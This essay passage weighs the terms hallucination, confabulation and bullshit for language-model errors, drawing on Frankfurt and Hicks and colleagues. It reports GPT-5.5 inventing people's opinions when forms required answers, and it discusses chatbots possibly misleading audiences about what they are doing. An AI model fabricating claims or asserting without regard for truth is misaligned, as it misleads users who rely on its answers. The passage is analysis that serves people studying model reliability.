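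Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater applied Frankfurt's idea to chatbots in their 2024 paper *ChatGPT is bullshit*. They object that "hallucination" and "confabulation" suggest something unusual happens when the output is false, although the model produces true and false sentences in the same way. They distinguish soft bullshit, which only requires a lack of concern for the truth, from hard bullshit, which also requires an attempt to mislead the audience about what the speaker is doing. They argue that ChatGPT's output is at least soft bullshit, and that it could be hard bullshit if a chatbot can have intentions.

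Each name suggests a prediction about when errors will happen:

| Name | Prediction | Evidence that fits | Evidence that doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | The model reports something absent as present, and stops when the real input is there | Diagnoses from missing X-rays | Wrong dates in closed-book answers, and mistakes about images that are present |
| Confabulation | The model fills gaps in its memory, and does so less when it has a record | Invented co-authors, and the improvement when GPT-5.4 had Renze's records | Errors about facts that the model gets right when asked separately |
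| Bullshit | What the model asserts doesn't depend on what it has reason to think is true | GPT-5.5 inventing people's opinions when a form required an answer | Models abstaining more when the question states a penalty for errors |

The term "hallucination" fits the fewest cases. In medicine it means perceiving something that isn't there, but a text-only model answering from memory has no senses. When a model misidentifies a butterfly in a photograph, the comparable medical term would be "illusion", the misperception of something real.

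"Confabulation" fits invented references and private memories much better, because the model lacks a detail and supplies a plausible one. But a gap in memory probably doesn't explain most of the factual errors that small models made while reasoning in tests by Hu, Hu and colleagues, because the models could usually answer correctly when asked about the same fact separately. Farquhar and colleagues use the term more narrowly, for wrong answers that change arbitrarily from one attempt to the next, so a misprint that the model learned and always repeats would not count.

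"Bullshit" draws attention to incentives, which the other two names leave out. GPT-5.5 rarely invented opinions in prose but always did so in forms with required fields, so its memory can't have been the main problem. One reply to Hicks and colleagues is that developers also reward models for accurate answers, and Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that the facts therefore help shape a model's internal states. The evidence on penalties supports this reply, since a model can abstain on the right questions only if its behaviour depends partly on how likely it is to be correct. But a careful bullshitter would also avoid claims that might get them caught, and Frankfurt defines bullshit by its motives, which behaviour alone may not reveal.

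The claim that a chatbot produces soft bullshit, meaning text produced without concern for the truth, is easier to establish but predicts less. A thermometer has no concern for the truth either, and its readings are usually right because the temperature controls them. We therefore can't infer how often a chatbot will be wrong from its lack of concern. To predict that, we need to know what determined the particular answer, such as a document, a well-learned fact or a format that left no room for "I don't know".
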